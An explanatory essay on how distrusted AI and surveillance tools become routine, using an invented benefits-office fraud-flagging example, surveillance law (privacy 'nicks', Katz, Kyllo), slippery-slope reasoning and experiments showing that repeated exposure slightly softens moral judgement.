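# How distrusted AI tools become normal, and whether scrutiny survives

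## What it means for an AI tool to become normal

Normalisation is the process by which people come to take a new or contested practice for granted. Sociologists have long studied how practices become routine in hospitals, households and offices, and since about 2024 a growing number of researchers have applied the idea to AI tools that screen job applicants, draft letters, read scans or sort claims. People often distrust such a tool at first and later use it without questioning it, and much of this research starts from the worry that their original reasons for distrust may still hold. That worry may be misplaced, since people who use a tool for years learn things about it that newcomers cannot know.

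In an invented example, a benefits office that pays housing support adopts a tool that reads each new claim and flags some as possible fraud. A flag stops payment until a clerk checks the file and either releases the money or opens an investigation. In the first month the clerks distrust the tool. They open every flagged file, complain in meetings that it unfairly flags people with irregular wages, and one asks the manager what data the supplier used to build it. By the third year nobody discusses it. The flag is a column on the screen next to the postcode, and new staff learn where to click.

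That silence could have very different causes, though a visitor in year three would see the same quiet office either way. Perhaps the clerks compared flags with outcomes over hundreds of cases, saw the supplier fix the problem with irregular wages, and stopped worrying because there was less to worry about. Or the fault may still be there and they have got used to it.

### Terms that come apart

*Familiarity* is the amount of contact a person has had with the tool. A clerk who has handled ten thousand of its flags is very familiar with it but may not know what it takes into account. An auditor who has read the technical documentation but never handled a claim is less familiar with the tool, despite knowing more about it. *Trust* is the belief that the tool, or the people who run it, will perform well and act acceptably. Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with the tool's reliability,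 as when a clerk believes flags on duplicate claims, where the tool is nearly always right, and doubts flags on irregular wages, where it is often wrong.

*Reliance* means acting on the tool's flags, whatever one believes about them, so a clerk can rely on the tool without trusting it. Suppose the office sets a target of forty files a day and requires a written justification each time a clerk overrides a flag. A clerk who thinks the tool is poor will still follow most of its flags.

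*Scrutiny* covers both checking the tool's outputs and questioning whether and how the office should use it. A person can do one without the other. A clerk may check every flagged file for three years and catch every mistake without ever asking whether a welfare office should score its claimants for dishonesty. Her union representative may raise only that question, without looking at any of the files.

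Staff in one study of Swedish primary care checked an AI tool's outputs but were late to question the tool itself. For *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, Larsson, Siira and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 doctors, nurses and other staff about a tool that questions patients online, rates the urgency of their symptoms and lists possible diagnoses. Managers had introduced it at least three to five years earlier. Staff often glanced at the tool's report and worked from the patient's own description of the problem. One doctor sometimes found the suggested diagnoses helpful but did not rely on them, and a nurse always went back to the older guidelines. Yet the staff knew of no formal evaluation of the tool, and some thought in hindsight that they should have asked more questions at the start. One psychologist spoke of getting "starstruck" by technology. The study can't show whether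 either kind of scrutiny had grown or shrunk, because the researchers interviewed each person only once, and five of the 14 had used the tool for less than a year.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Reading a sample of the flagged files may be enough if one flag in fifty is wrong and a wrong flag delays the claimant by a day, but a clerk who reads only a sample is complacent if one flag in five is wrong and a wrong flag stops the claimant's rent money. Judging whether a fall in checking is complacency therefore requires knowing how often the tool errs and how serious its errors are. *Automation bias*, which complacency makes more likely, is the mistake of following a wrong flag or paying a fraudulent claim because no flag appeared.

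*Ethical complacency* means no longer asking whether a use of a tool is fair or justified, even though the reasons for asking remain. If the supplier really did fix the fault with irregular wages, the clerks are not being complacent when they stop raising it. Ethical complacency is harder to establish than automation complacency because people disagree about which reasons for asking were good, and measuring error rates can't settle that disagreement.

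*Oversight*, finally, is an arrangement that gives someone the duty, the information and the power to check a system and to stop or correct it. A team leader who signs off each week's stopped payments, but cannot see why the tool flagged them and cannot release one, has the duty but lacks the information and the power. Oversight is distinct from how staff feel about the tool, so a good arrangement can still work when they are bored. If the office picks fifty flagged files at random every month and has an outsider decide them afresh, errors will surface however relaxed the regular staff have become.

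### Common and acceptable

"Normal" can mean common or acceptable. In *Living Above The Algorithm*, a review of research on AI, ethics and normalisation, McLoughlin (2026) warns that people can mistake one for the other. Fraud flags might be unfair even if every benefits office in the country used them, while a rare practice, such as letting claimants answer a flag before payment stops, might be acceptable.

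McLoughlin does not treat normalisation as bad in itself, and points out that a normalised tool often replaces a worse practice. Before it adopted the tool, the invented office may have opened investigations based on anonymous tip-offs from neighbours.

The review also distinguishes the normalisation *of* AI, such as the clerks' growing ease with the tool, from normalisation *using* AI. As an example of the second, if the tool mostly flags people with irregular wages, the clerks may come to regard irregular wages as suspicious in themselves, and that attitude could survive long after the office has switched the tool off.

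### How a practice becomes routine

One influential answer comes from health research. As May, Mair and colleagues (2009), in *Development of a theory of implementation and integration*, recount, it began with a puzzle about telemedicine. Systems that seemed to have spread widely kept failing to become part of clinical routine, even where professionals liked them and had political backing. Goodwill was evidently not enough. May and Finch (2009), in *Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices*, set out the resulting Normalisation Process Theory, on which a practice becomes routine because people do four sorts of work:

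- *Coherence* is making sense of the practice. The clerks have to settle what a flag means and how it differs from a tip-off.
- *Cognitive participation* is getting people to commit. Somebody has to champion the tool, and the clerks have to accept that handling flags is properly part of their job.
- *Collective action* is carrying the practice out: who opens the flagged files, with what training and in how much time.
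- *Reflexive monitoring* is appraising it, whether formally with error statistics or informally over coffee.

These do not follow a fixed order, and May and Finch argue that a practice lasts only while people keep investing in it.

May and Finch also regard a shift from explicit to tacit appraisal as an important sign that a practice has become embedded. The benefits office makes this shift when the Monday complaints stop. That is good news for a manager trying to establish a useful procedure, but it may be when the trouble starts for a claimant with a mistaken flag. May and Finch set out to explain how practices take hold, which is a separate question from whether they deserve to.

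Their account also allows for professionals to become warier of a technology as they use it. Their running example is a service, which did not involve AI, in which dermatologists diagnosed skin disease from digital images instead of seeing the patient. The doctors' confidence in remote diagnosis kept falling as they struggled to make sense of the images.

May and Finch restrict the theory to deliberate work in formal organisations and leave out mere habituation, a large omission for anyone worried about habit. Domestication theory covers habit more fully. *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (Haddon, 2007) traces it to work that Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley published in 1992 on how households take in televisions, computers and telephones. The metaphor is the taming of wild animals. A household manages the device's entry (appropriation), gives it a physical and symbolic place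 (objectification), fits it into daily routines (incorporation) and displays it to others in ways that tell them something about the household (conversion). Later researchers applied the idea to workplaces, and it suits the benefits office well enough. The tool enters through procurement, moves from a separate terminal to a column on the main screen, becomes the step after the identity check, and appears in the annual report as evidence of a modern service.

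Taming need not be permanent. *Conceptualizing Re-Domestication* (Peil and Röser, 2023) describes it as an open process that can settle for years and then start again. The paper draws on repeated interviews with 25 German couples between 2008 and 2016. Most of the couples at first kept the internet in a separate room because they associated it with work. Three years later, a slight majority had brought it into their shared living space and renegotiated their evenings. New technology, a house move or a divorce can reopen a settled routine. In the benefits office, a new claims system might raise questions about the tool again after the silence of year three, as might a newspaper story about a family who lost their home over a mistaken flag.

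### The claim in four links

The worry about the benefits office is really a chain of four claims:

1. Contact with an AI tool softens people's perceptions that it is unfair, opaque or risky.
2. People whose perceptions have softened check the tool less.
3. Harms then go unnoticed that the earlier checking would have caught.
4. Stated ethical principles do not fill the gap.

Each of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right. Contact with a tool can harden perceptions of it, as it did for the dermatologists. Checking can collapse because the manager raised the daily target. The clerks would then be as suspicious as before but too busy to act on it, and a remedy aimed at their attitudes would not help. The claim about unnoticed harm depends on the clerks' checks having caught something in the past. If they always approved flags after a glance at the file, little is lost when they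 stop glancing, and if claimants appeal quickly and win, harms may come to light without the clerks. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that stated principles alone are not enough, but an office whose published code requires it to re-examine a random sample of flags has more than a statement of values.

A chain of claims is also less likely to be true than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of four links a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. They should then give the whole chain about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). Good evidence for one link, such as a survey in which regular users of AI express less concern than others, therefore falls far short of establishing that harms are going unseen.

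### How much researchers have measured

McLoughlin's review gives a rough idea of how far research that uses the term "normalisation" has tested any of this. In January 2026 McLoughlin searched two databases for work that mentioned AI, ethics or morals, and normalisation, and found 150 records. Many were about normalisation in the statistical sense of rescaling data. Screening left 46 papers, all but one of them from 2024 or later.

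Of the 46 papers, 31 discussed ethical or cultural drift over time, either voicing concern about it or offering evidence of it. Only three explicitly examined normalisation as a staged process, and only two applied an existing theory of normalisation, one of them using May and Finch's. McLoughlin found little on methods for detecting normalisation as it happens, and a notable absence of work on how fast it should happen. The 46 papers did, however, make 587 recommendations, an average of nearly thirteen each.

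Writers who use the word "normalisation" seem mostly to have described or feared the process without following it from one stage to the next. Others may still have measured the links, since much of the relevant evidence is likely to be in other literatures, under other names. McLoughlin deliberately left "domestication" and "institutionalization" out of the search, and worked alone, with no second coder to catch errors of judgement. Opinion polls and experiments on how often people catch a machine's mistakes would not normally mention normalisation at all.

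In *Improving the normalization of complex interventions*, Finch, Girling and colleagues (2018) built a questionnaire called NoMAD to track whether a new practice becomes normal, and tested it on staff in six projects, mostly in health care. It has three questions, answered from 0 to 10, on how familiar the practice feels, whether it is now a normal part of work, and whether it will become one. Another twenty statements cover the four kinds of work in Normalisation Process Theory.

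Two small studies, neither of them about AI, have since asked staff these questions more than once. In *Development, Feasibility, and Appreciation of the Collaborative Integrated Depression Care (IDECA) Project*, a Belgian study with 22 respondents, familiarity rose by 3.88 points in the first four months and was still rising slowly in the last four, while the reported gains in normality came in the first eight months. In *A mixed-methods multi-site case study of a person-centred intervention for constant observation*, hospital staff trying a new way of watching over patients with dementia gave it a median rating of 6 out of 10 for normality after six or seven weeks, and the same rating about five weeks later, despite their continued contact with it.

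Even NoMAD would not answer the main question about the benefits office, because none of its 23 items covers how often staff check a system's output or whether the system treats the people it affects fairly. To test the first two links there, a researcher would have to ask the clerks in the first month and again in the third year how fair and how risky they thought the tool was. Both times, the researcher would also have to count the flagged files the clerks opened and find out how often the tool was wrong.

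## The argument that growing used to a technology can mislead moral judgement

Suppose the clerks in the benefits office rate the fraud tool as fairer in year three than in the first month. They have more experience by then, but some philosophers and lawyers who write about surveillance think it is often a mistake to treat the later rating as the better one. Selinger and Rhee argue in *Normalizing Surveillance* (2021) that living with widespread surveillance typically makes people view it more favourably. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan add in *Privacy Nicks*, a 2024 law-review article, that American privacy law turns this growing comfort into weaker legal protection. Both works are about cameras, face recognition and tracking, but much of their reasoning would apply to any tool that people can get used to.

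### From familiar to acceptable to lawful

The argument starts with the claim that people stop noticing what they meet every day. Selinger and Rhee call the result *unexceptional habituation*, in which surveillance becomes so commonplace that nobody thinks it worth examining. In *How the Brain Encourages Us to Ignore Rising Injustice* (The New York Times, 2024), a neuroscientist and a law professor make a similar claim about politics, that a threat provokes less emotion and resistance if it starts small and grows slowly. At this stage, people have stopped thinking about the camera over the shop door but have not yet come to approve of it.

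People may come to approve of a technology as they grow used to it, because they partly read "normal" as "acceptable". Bear and Knobe's experiments suggest that people judge how normal something is by both how common and how good it is, so a practice that merely becomes more common may also come to seem better. Selinger and Rhee call this *favourably disposed normalisation*. It can change how people feel without changing their moral beliefs. Hartzog and colleagues imagine two people who both think it ethically troubling to use Facebook, only one of whom thinks it normal. That person may feel less bad about using it, and so be slower to leave. Both would give the same answer to a survey asking whether using Facebook was ethical.

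If both steps hold, approval can rise without anyone gaining a new reason for it. Selinger and Rhee see this as a threat to autonomy, because people end up holding beliefs about surveillance for no reason, or for no good reason. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by pointing to how it was formed. The argument doesn't settle whether the cameras do any harm. But if people would have grown comfortable with harmful cameras just as readily as with harmless ones, their comfort is not evidence of which kind they have.

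The psychology behind these steps is unsettled. In 2021 Selinger and Rhee wrote that findings in moral psychology supported their claim. Three years later Hartzog and colleagues, including Selinger, conceded that it was an open question whether favourably disposed normalisation exists, how widespread it is, and whether it carries over between settings. They want studies that follow people over time, but fear that normalisation will have gone too far if lawmakers wait for the results.

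The last step concerns the law. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), after federal agents had listened to a man's calls from a telephone booth, Justice Harlan proposed a test that American judges still use. Under this test, the Constitution protects a person's privacy where the person expects it and society is prepared to call that expectation reasonable. If people come to expect less privacy, a judge who applies the test may find that they have a right to less. The law professor Anthony Amsterdam pointed out in 1974 that a government could lower everyone's expectations by announcing on television every half-hour that it was watching them.

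In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police had searched a house when they pointed a heat-sensing device at it without a warrant, partly because such devices were not in general public use. Justice Stevens objected that protection would then fade as the devices spread, even though the threat to privacy would be growing. Whether protection fades in this way depends on the kind of law. A statute that forbids a named use outright still applies after the public gets used to the technology, at least until legislators amend it.

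### Nicks and chops

Hartzog and colleagues think that judges and lawmakers overlook most of this because it happens in small pieces. A *privacy nick*, in their terms, is a use of technology that lets others know or use more about people but carries little or no immediate risk of harm. A *privacy chop* carries a risk that is significant, immediate and unreasonable. They suggest four questions for telling the two apart:

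- How much cheaper or easier does the technology make it to watch people?
- How far does it depart from what people are used to?
- How much power does it give, or seem to give, to whoever is watching?
- How many people does it affect?

If the answer to even one of these is "not much", the intrusion may be a nick. Courts tend to ignore nicks because they look for a concrete injury, treat people who go out in public or click "I agree" as having waived their privacy, and judge each act on its own, so many small intrusions never count as a large one.

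Clearview AI, an American company, is the article's main example of a chop. It copied more than three billion images of faces from the web and gave police forces a tool to match a stranger's photograph to a name. Most people learned of it from a newspaper investigation in January 2020. They had not imagined that a private company could build such a database, and almost overnight they lost much of their anonymity in public. Facebook and Twitter demanded that the company stop copying images.

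Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera, looks like a chop on three of the four questions. It makes filming a street cheap, Amazon has worked closely with the police, and the company sold more than 1.4 million of them in 2020. But banks and shops had filmed people for decades, so a camera on a neighbour's door seemed a small addition. Ring's marketing has also emphasised harmless uses. *No, Ring surveillance isn't neighborly vigilance*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Berkeley Beacon, discusses Ring's 2026 Super Bowl advertisement, which promoted a feature that looks for lost pets.

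Apple's Face ID, which has unlocked phones by scanning their owners' faces since 2017, is a much milder case. The phone encrypts the scan and stores it on the device, so nobody gains a central list of names and faces, and Hartzog and colleagues consider it barely an encroachment. They worry that it may prepare people to accept systems that pick strangers out of a crowd. That is a different task from confirming that a face belongs to the phone's owner, but someone who holds their face up to a scanner many times a day may find it less alarming. They cite studies in which people who are more familiar with a technology also accept it more readily, though such studies cannot show whether the familiarity or the acceptance came first.

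Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, drew mockery and anger after its launch in 2013, and Google eventually dropped it. Within ten years, similar products from Meta and Apple were causing more excitement than horror. Hartzog and colleagues attribute the change to shifting norms. They may be right, but the products had also changed, and a person who disliked Glass but wanted the later ones might have been responding to those differences.

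One of the four questions, how far a device departs from what people are used to, has a different answer as people get used to more devices. A doorbell camera that would have been a chop in 1985 is a nick now. Habituation therefore partly determines which intrusions count as small. This supports what Hartzog and colleagues say about the law, but it makes "nick" a poor measure of how serious an intrusion is.

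They also acknowledge that a harm that is minor for one person can be severe for another. Most people in a city where the police use face recognition will never notice it. But Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* includes her case and counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States from such errors by March 2026.

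### Whether small steps lead to large ones

The claim that small losses of privacy will add up to its end is a slippery-slope argument, and such arguments have a poor reputation. The standard objection is that people see where things are heading and institutions correct course. American law offers some support for this objection. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that when a new tool greatly expands police power, courts strengthen constitutional protection to restore the earlier balance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), for instance, the Supreme Court extended protection to records of where a person's mobile phone has been. Companies sometimes retreat too. Meta announced in 2021 that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system and delete the templates it used to identify people.

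In reply, Hartzog and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argued in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that we can often identify what would push people from one step to the next. Falling cost is one such mechanism. For example, a community might buy ordinary street cameras and decide against face recognition. Years later, the software might be so cheap that adding it to the existing cameras looks like a bargain.

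A hypothetical council of nine members shows how this could work. Two members want cameras and face recognition at any price. Four want ordinary cameras but oppose face recognition on principle. The other three don't mind surveillance but will pay at most £200,000 for any security measure. The cameras cost £1 million and pass by six votes to three. Face recognition would cost another £600,000 and fails by seven votes to two. Eight years later, the price of the software has dropped to £50,000. The three members who objected only to the price now vote with the two enthusiasts, and face recognition passes by five votes to four.

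Nobody on the council has changed their mind about privacy. If the council had refused the cameras in the first year, a complete system in year eight would have cost £1.05 million, assuming camera prices had not changed. The thrifty members would have voted against it, and it would have failed seven to two. The four members who opposed face recognition on principle made it affordable by voting for the cameras.

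This slope does not require anyone to grow used to the cameras, and a survey of how residents felt about them would not detect it. The four could have blocked it fairly simply by refusing to vote for the cameras unless the council also adopted a rule requiring six votes for any new function. The upgrade would then have failed with its five votes, provided a later majority could not repeal the rule.

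Volokh also described slopes that change attitudes, where people take the existence of a law as a sign that it is right. This is closer to what Selinger and Rhee have in mind, and it could combine with falling cost. If eight years of ordinary cameras changed the mind of just one of the four principled members, the upgrade would get its six votes.

It is harder to say how often institutions correct course in practice. Clearview kept growing after the outcry, and by October 2021 it claimed to have ten billion images. Sundquist (2023), in *Surveillance Normalization*, notes that most of the laws that expanded American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were still in force. Aradau and McCluskey (2021), in *Making Digital Surveillance Unacceptable?*, observe that surveillance has spread and gained legal backing in the name of security despite extensive criticism and campaigning.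 That counts against the idea that institutions reliably correct themselves. It also suggests that surveillance can expand while many people still object to it, so its growth alone does not show that they have got used to it.

Hartzog and colleagues say in one place that a slippery-slope claim is only about what to expect, and that people can prevent the outcome by weakening whatever drives it. Elsewhere they call an irreversible loss of privacy inevitable unless the law confronts "nicks", or small intrusions on privacy. *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, which Hartzog later wrote with Selinger and Rhee, argues that only a ban on face recognition can stop the slide. The examples support the first, more modest claim. They show that a slide is possible and that several forces encourage it, but Carpenter and Facebook's retreat show that people sometimes stop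 or reverse it.

### When the first reaction was the mistake

People who grow comfortable with a technology they first distrusted can easily be correcting a mistake. In 1971 the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that attempting *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF) would be wrong, because nobody could know beforehand that the children would be healthy. The theologian Paul Ramsey made a similar case the following year. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in 1978, and millions more have followed, most of them healthy. Robert Edwards, who had developed the technique with Patrick Steptoe and Jean Purdy, won a Nobel Prize for it in 2010.

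Repetition may well have made IVF seem less strange, but people also gained evidence about it as they grew used to it. Kass's objection was partly a prediction about children's health, which doctors could test by examining the children. Britain has had a statutory regulator since 1991, which licenses clinics and publishes their results. The Catholic Church still objects that IVF separates procreation from sex and often involves destroying embryos. Experience did much less to answer these objections, because they are not predictions. People who came to accept IVF because the children were healthy had a relevant reason, though it could not settle every question that IVF raised.

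Experience with surveillance is less informative than experience with IVF. Parents and doctors would have noticed if IVF children had been unusually sick, but most people who walk past a face recognition camera will never hear about its wrong matches.

Early distrust can also come from attachment to how things are. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) proposes a way to detect this *status quo bias*. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to ask whether they think it would also be bad to reduce it. A person who says yes to both is claiming that the present level is about as good as it could be, and should be able to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord were writing about enhancing human intelligence, but the test also works for street cameras. A resident who opposes any new camera, and would also oppose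 removing one, should be able to explain why the current number is right. There may be a good reason, such as that the council has already put cameras at all the dangerous junctions and nowhere else.

Hartzog and colleagues pass this test easily, since they object to much of the surveillance that already exists. It is less clear whether people who have grown used to cameras would pass. Because the status quo changes, the same bias could lead a town to resist cameras in year one, when it has none, and to defend them in year ten, when it has two hundred. Neither judgement is sounder because of when it was made. One way to check the later one is to ask residents whether they would install the cameras today if the streets had none.

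### Accepting without approving

People may also stop objecting without coming to approve. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow's *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019) describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow regard this resignation as a rational response, and argue that companies encourage it, for example by writing privacy policies in vague or technical language. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), an earlier survey they ran with Michael Hennessy, 58% of American adults said both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little.

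People who are resigned to a technology can look the same as people who are content with it. A writer in The Nation (2025) describes queuing at an airport checkpoint that scanned travellers' faces. The man in front declined the scan, and the officer checked his boarding pass instead. The writer and her partner then declined too, and she says they may never opt in again. This is only an anecdote, but anyone counting scans would have mistaken the couple for willing users any time they had accepted a scan before.

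Other cases are harder to classify. Sundquist reports a study in which researchers interviewed American adults about an imaginary COVID-19 tracking app, linked to a smart thermometer, that would keep collecting and sharing data after the outbreak had ended. Participants routinely expected its makers to profit by passing the data to unknown third parties, yet they accepted this for the greater good. Sundquist treats this as evidence that people are becoming used to pandemic surveillance. But the participants seem to have been weighing reasons, since they identified a drawback and judged that the benefit outweighed it. Because the app was imaginary, the study also cannot show that long exposure to a real one had weakened anyone's objections.

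Rationalisation lies between resignation and approval. The management researchers Nathanael Fast and Arthur Jago, whose work Sundquist also discusses, suggest that people who think a surveillance technology is here to stay find it easier to decide that they don't much mind it. Someone who is resigned still objects, and may act on that objection once offered a practical way to refuse. A new opt-out button may make little difference to someone who has talked themselves out of objecting.

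### When the standards move as well

Saying that people's judgement has improved or decayed requires a standard, and technology may change that standard too. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra writes of *technomoral change*, in which technology and morality reshape each other. The contraceptive pill, a common example, made contraception much more reliable and so weakened one practical reason for the rule against sex outside marriage. Anyone who judged the pill by the sexual morality of 1950 was using a standard that the pill later helped to change.

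John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), set out several ways technology can change morality. It can add options, make decisions easier or harder, and make new relationships possible. Within existing relationships, it can alter what people expect of one another or shift power between them. It can also change how people perceive a situation, through new information or metaphors. Doorbell cameras could plausibly change expectations between neighbours. Once nearly every house in a street has one, a householder with no footage to offer after a burglary next door may seem unneighbourly, though nobody would have thought so before.

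If this is right, approval may rise because people are applying a new standard, rather than because they have learned something or grown numb. It still makes sense to ask what caused the new standard. The pill changed the consequences of sex, which are relevant to how people should judge it, but seeing a camera every day doesn't change the camera's consequences.

### Two towns

A thought experiment can help separate warranted approval from habit. Two towns, Easton and Weston, put the same face recognition cameras on their high streets, with the same software and error rate. In both towns, approval rises from 35% of residents to 60% over five years. Every three months, Easton's police publish how many alerts the cameras gave, how many were wrong, and which groups the wrong ones affected. Anyone they stop by mistake can complain to an independent panel, which can order compensation or suspend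 the system. Weston publishes nothing, and residents with a complaint can write to the police.

The change in Easton is better justified, because approval there would probably have risen less if the cameras had worked badly. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that someone who knows nothing else thinks there is a 50% chance that the cameras work well. In Easton, say there is an 80% chance of such a rise in approval if they work well and a 20% chance if they work badly, since people would hear about the bad figures. On learning of the rise, that person should raise their estimate from 50% to 80% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2)). In Weston, people get used to the cameras either way, so say the two chances are 80% and 70%. The same rise should then move the estimate only from 50% to about 53% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7)). A rise in approval is weak evidence that the cameras work well if approval would have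 risen anyway.

Weston's residents have five years of experience with the system, but people learn very little about a camera's mistakes by walking past it. If the system leads police to stop one resident in 5,000 by mistake each year, a person with 150 acquaintances has only about a 14% chance of knowing anyone it has happened to after five years. That assumes the mistakes fall evenly, which they may not. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters, and the Federation of American Scientists says bad matches led to confrontations and bans, disproportionately for customers in non-white neighbourhoods. Customers at branches elsewhere could truthfully have said that they had never seen a problem.

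Easton's residents may also be acting out of habit, and perhaps hardly anyone reads the figures. That need not matter if journalists or the panel would warn them of problems, but a single rise in approval cannot show whether evidence had anything to do with it. A bad quarter would be a better test. If the error rate doubled, the local paper reported it, and approval kept rising as before, Easton would look much more like Weston.

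The panel also changes what Easton's residents are approving of. A mistaken stop that brings an apology and compensation within a month is a lesser wrong than one with no remedy. So even if residents of both towns knew everything about the cameras' accuracy, those in Easton would have more reason to approve of them.

Easton's figures can justify confidence that the cameras work and that the panel corrects mistakes, but they don't show whether a town should identify the people who walk down its high street. Hartzog and colleagues raise a similar concern about Amazon's Just Walk Out system, which uses cameras and sensors to bill shoppers as they leave. Amazon let Whole Foods customers opt out and pay at a self-checkout, and said it did not plan to use the video for advertising. Hartzog and colleagues still conclude that the system set the public on a slippery slope, and they would presumably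 say the same of Easton. Better accuracy would not reassure them, because a system that never made a mistake would leave nobody anonymous.

Easton could partly meet this objection by switching the cameras off every five years unless residents vote to renew them. Habit might still sway the vote, but supporters would have to argue for the cameras again and could no longer treat silence as consent.

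## Experiments on repetition and moral judgement

An experiment can separate the effect of getting used to something from the effect of learning about it. Researchers randomly choose what people will encounter repeatedly, and keep each encounter nearly identical so that later ones add little information. If people's judgement still softens, repetition itself is probably the cause. Psychologists have run several experiments of this kind, though with descriptions of wrongdoing, not AI tools.

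### What people count as normal

In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe studied how people decide what is normal by asking 92 online participants about 20 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third guessed the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what amount was normal. The guesses for average daily television came to about four hours, and the normal amount came to about three. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance.

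Across the 20 quantities, what people thought was average and what they thought was ideal both helped to predict what they called normal, with the average counting about twice as much. Three further studies found a similar mixture. Both the average and the ideal affected when people called something "large" and which members of a category they thought of as typical. In the last study, people learned about an unfamiliar category and combined what they had heard about how common and how good things were into a single sense of what was normal.

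If more and more benefits offices adopt fraud flags, the flags should therefore come to seem more normal, even to people whose moral views have stayed the same. These studies measured how beliefs about what is common and what is good shape beliefs about what is normal. They did not test whether a practice also comes to seem better as more people take it up. In *Caught in the normalisation trap*, a newspaper article on what their results imply, Bear and Knobe argue that people seldom stop to distinguish the typical from the acceptable. They may be right, but the answers to the television question show that people can do it, since participants apparently thought that the average person watched more than a normal amount.

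### Reading about the same wrong again

Daniel Effron's experiments test the missing step more directly by measuring moral judgement. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reported seven experiments with 3,301 people of 55 nationalities. Participants read short descriptions of bad behaviour, including business misconduct, sharing fake news and everyday wrongs. They later rated these alongside new ones, and judged the behaviour they had already read about to be less unethical and less deserving of punishment.

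In those experiments, only minutes passed between the first reading and the rating. Outside a laboratory, people hear about a scandal over days, with other things on their minds, and their anger might recover in between. For *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical* (2023), Pillai, Fazio and Effron therefore sent five headlines a day for 15 days to the phones of 607 American adults. Participants earned five cents each time they rated how interesting a headline was. The headlines included eight false ones about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. The researchers sent some of these eight only once and others every day.

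On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical the behaviour was in the eight repeated headlines and eight new ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The new headlines averaged 80.85 and the repeated ones 79.40. Hardly anyone seems to have been trying to please the researchers, since only three of the 607 participants mentioned a link between repetition and moral judgement when asked what the study was about.

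More repetition softened the ratings further, but by less each time. On the curve that Pillai and colleagues fitted, each doubling of the number of viewings lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, so a headline seen 16 times would score about 2.2 points below one seen once. An earlier experiment by Effron found no significant difference between two viewings and six, perhaps because later viewings have so little effect.

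The repeated headlines also seemed truer to participants, who rated them 51 on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true" and the new ones 47, although all the headlines were false. Repetition can thus make a person more convinced that something bad happened but slightly less bothered by it.

### Blunted feelings or a sense that it happens all the time

Two explanations fit this pattern. A description may provoke less anger each time it is repeated (emotional blunting), and people judge a wrong partly by how angry it makes them. Alternatively, a familiar wrong may seem less unusual, and people are more lenient towards behaviour they think is widespread. Bear and Knobe's work suggests a mechanism close to the second explanation.

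Pillai and colleagues measured both anger and unusualness. For each, they estimated how much repetition lowered it and multiplied that by how strongly it predicted participants' moral ratings. They attributed roughly 1.0 of the total fall of about 1.4 points to anger and 0.25 to unusualness. This kind of analysis can't establish what caused what, because the researchers controlled how often people saw a headline but not how angry it made them. Someone who has decided that an act is not so bad may be less angry for that reason.

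The repetition effect disappeared in an experiment where Effron told participants to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion, which is better evidence for blunting. Effron found only mixed support for the explanation based on what people think is usual.

Repetition can also make people condemn a wrong more harshly, because hearing about it from several sources may lead them to infer that it is notorious. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested this in five experiments with 3,939 participants, who read about corporate wrongdoing from three different news outlets or individuals. In the first two experiments, Brady and Effron asked how the stories made people feel and how infamous and how unusual the behaviour seemed, then estimated how repetition affected moral judgement through each of these separately. The results supported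 their view that repetition softens condemnation by blunting feelings and strengthens it by making the behaviour seem infamous. They included unusualness as an alternative path, and their account doesn't depend on it.

The blunting effect of repetition usually outweighed the effect of infamy, and repetition lowered condemnation in the second experiment and in two supplementary ones. In the third experiment, Brady and Effron made the infamy obvious by telling participants that each repeated story had drawn over a million negative reactions. Participants still felt less strongly about the repeated stories, but they condemned the behaviour about as much as before.

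Something similar may happen in the benefits office. While clerks still complain about the fraud tool every Monday, they remind a colleague whose own annoyance has faded that other people think something is wrong. By year three the complaints have stopped, so the colleague no longer gets that reminder. This extends the findings well beyond headlines, but it suggests that silence could help cause acceptance of the tool as well as seeming to be a sign of it.

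### How small the effect is

The supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* reports an experiment in which 1,003 British participants rated 14 corporate wrongs after seeing headlines about half of them from other news outlets. The familiar wrongs averaged 68.65 and the new ones 70.52, a gap of 1.87 points.

The supplement reports a *dz* of 0.11 for this effect. *dz* is the average gap between each person's ratings of familiar and new items, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, which measures how widely they vary from person to person. That standard deviation must be about 17 points (1.87 ÷ 0.11). Much of the variation is luck, because some wrongs were worse than others and each person had already seen a random selection of them. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 54 people in 100 would rate the familiar wrongs more leniently and 46 would rate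 them more harshly, compared with an even split if there were no effect.

Participants' ratings depended far more on what a company had done than on how often they had read about it. Average ratings of the 14 wrongs had a standard deviation of about 16 points, more than eight times the effect of repetition. Participants still placed the familiar wrongs more than two-thirds of the way up the scale, so repetition did not make them seem acceptable.

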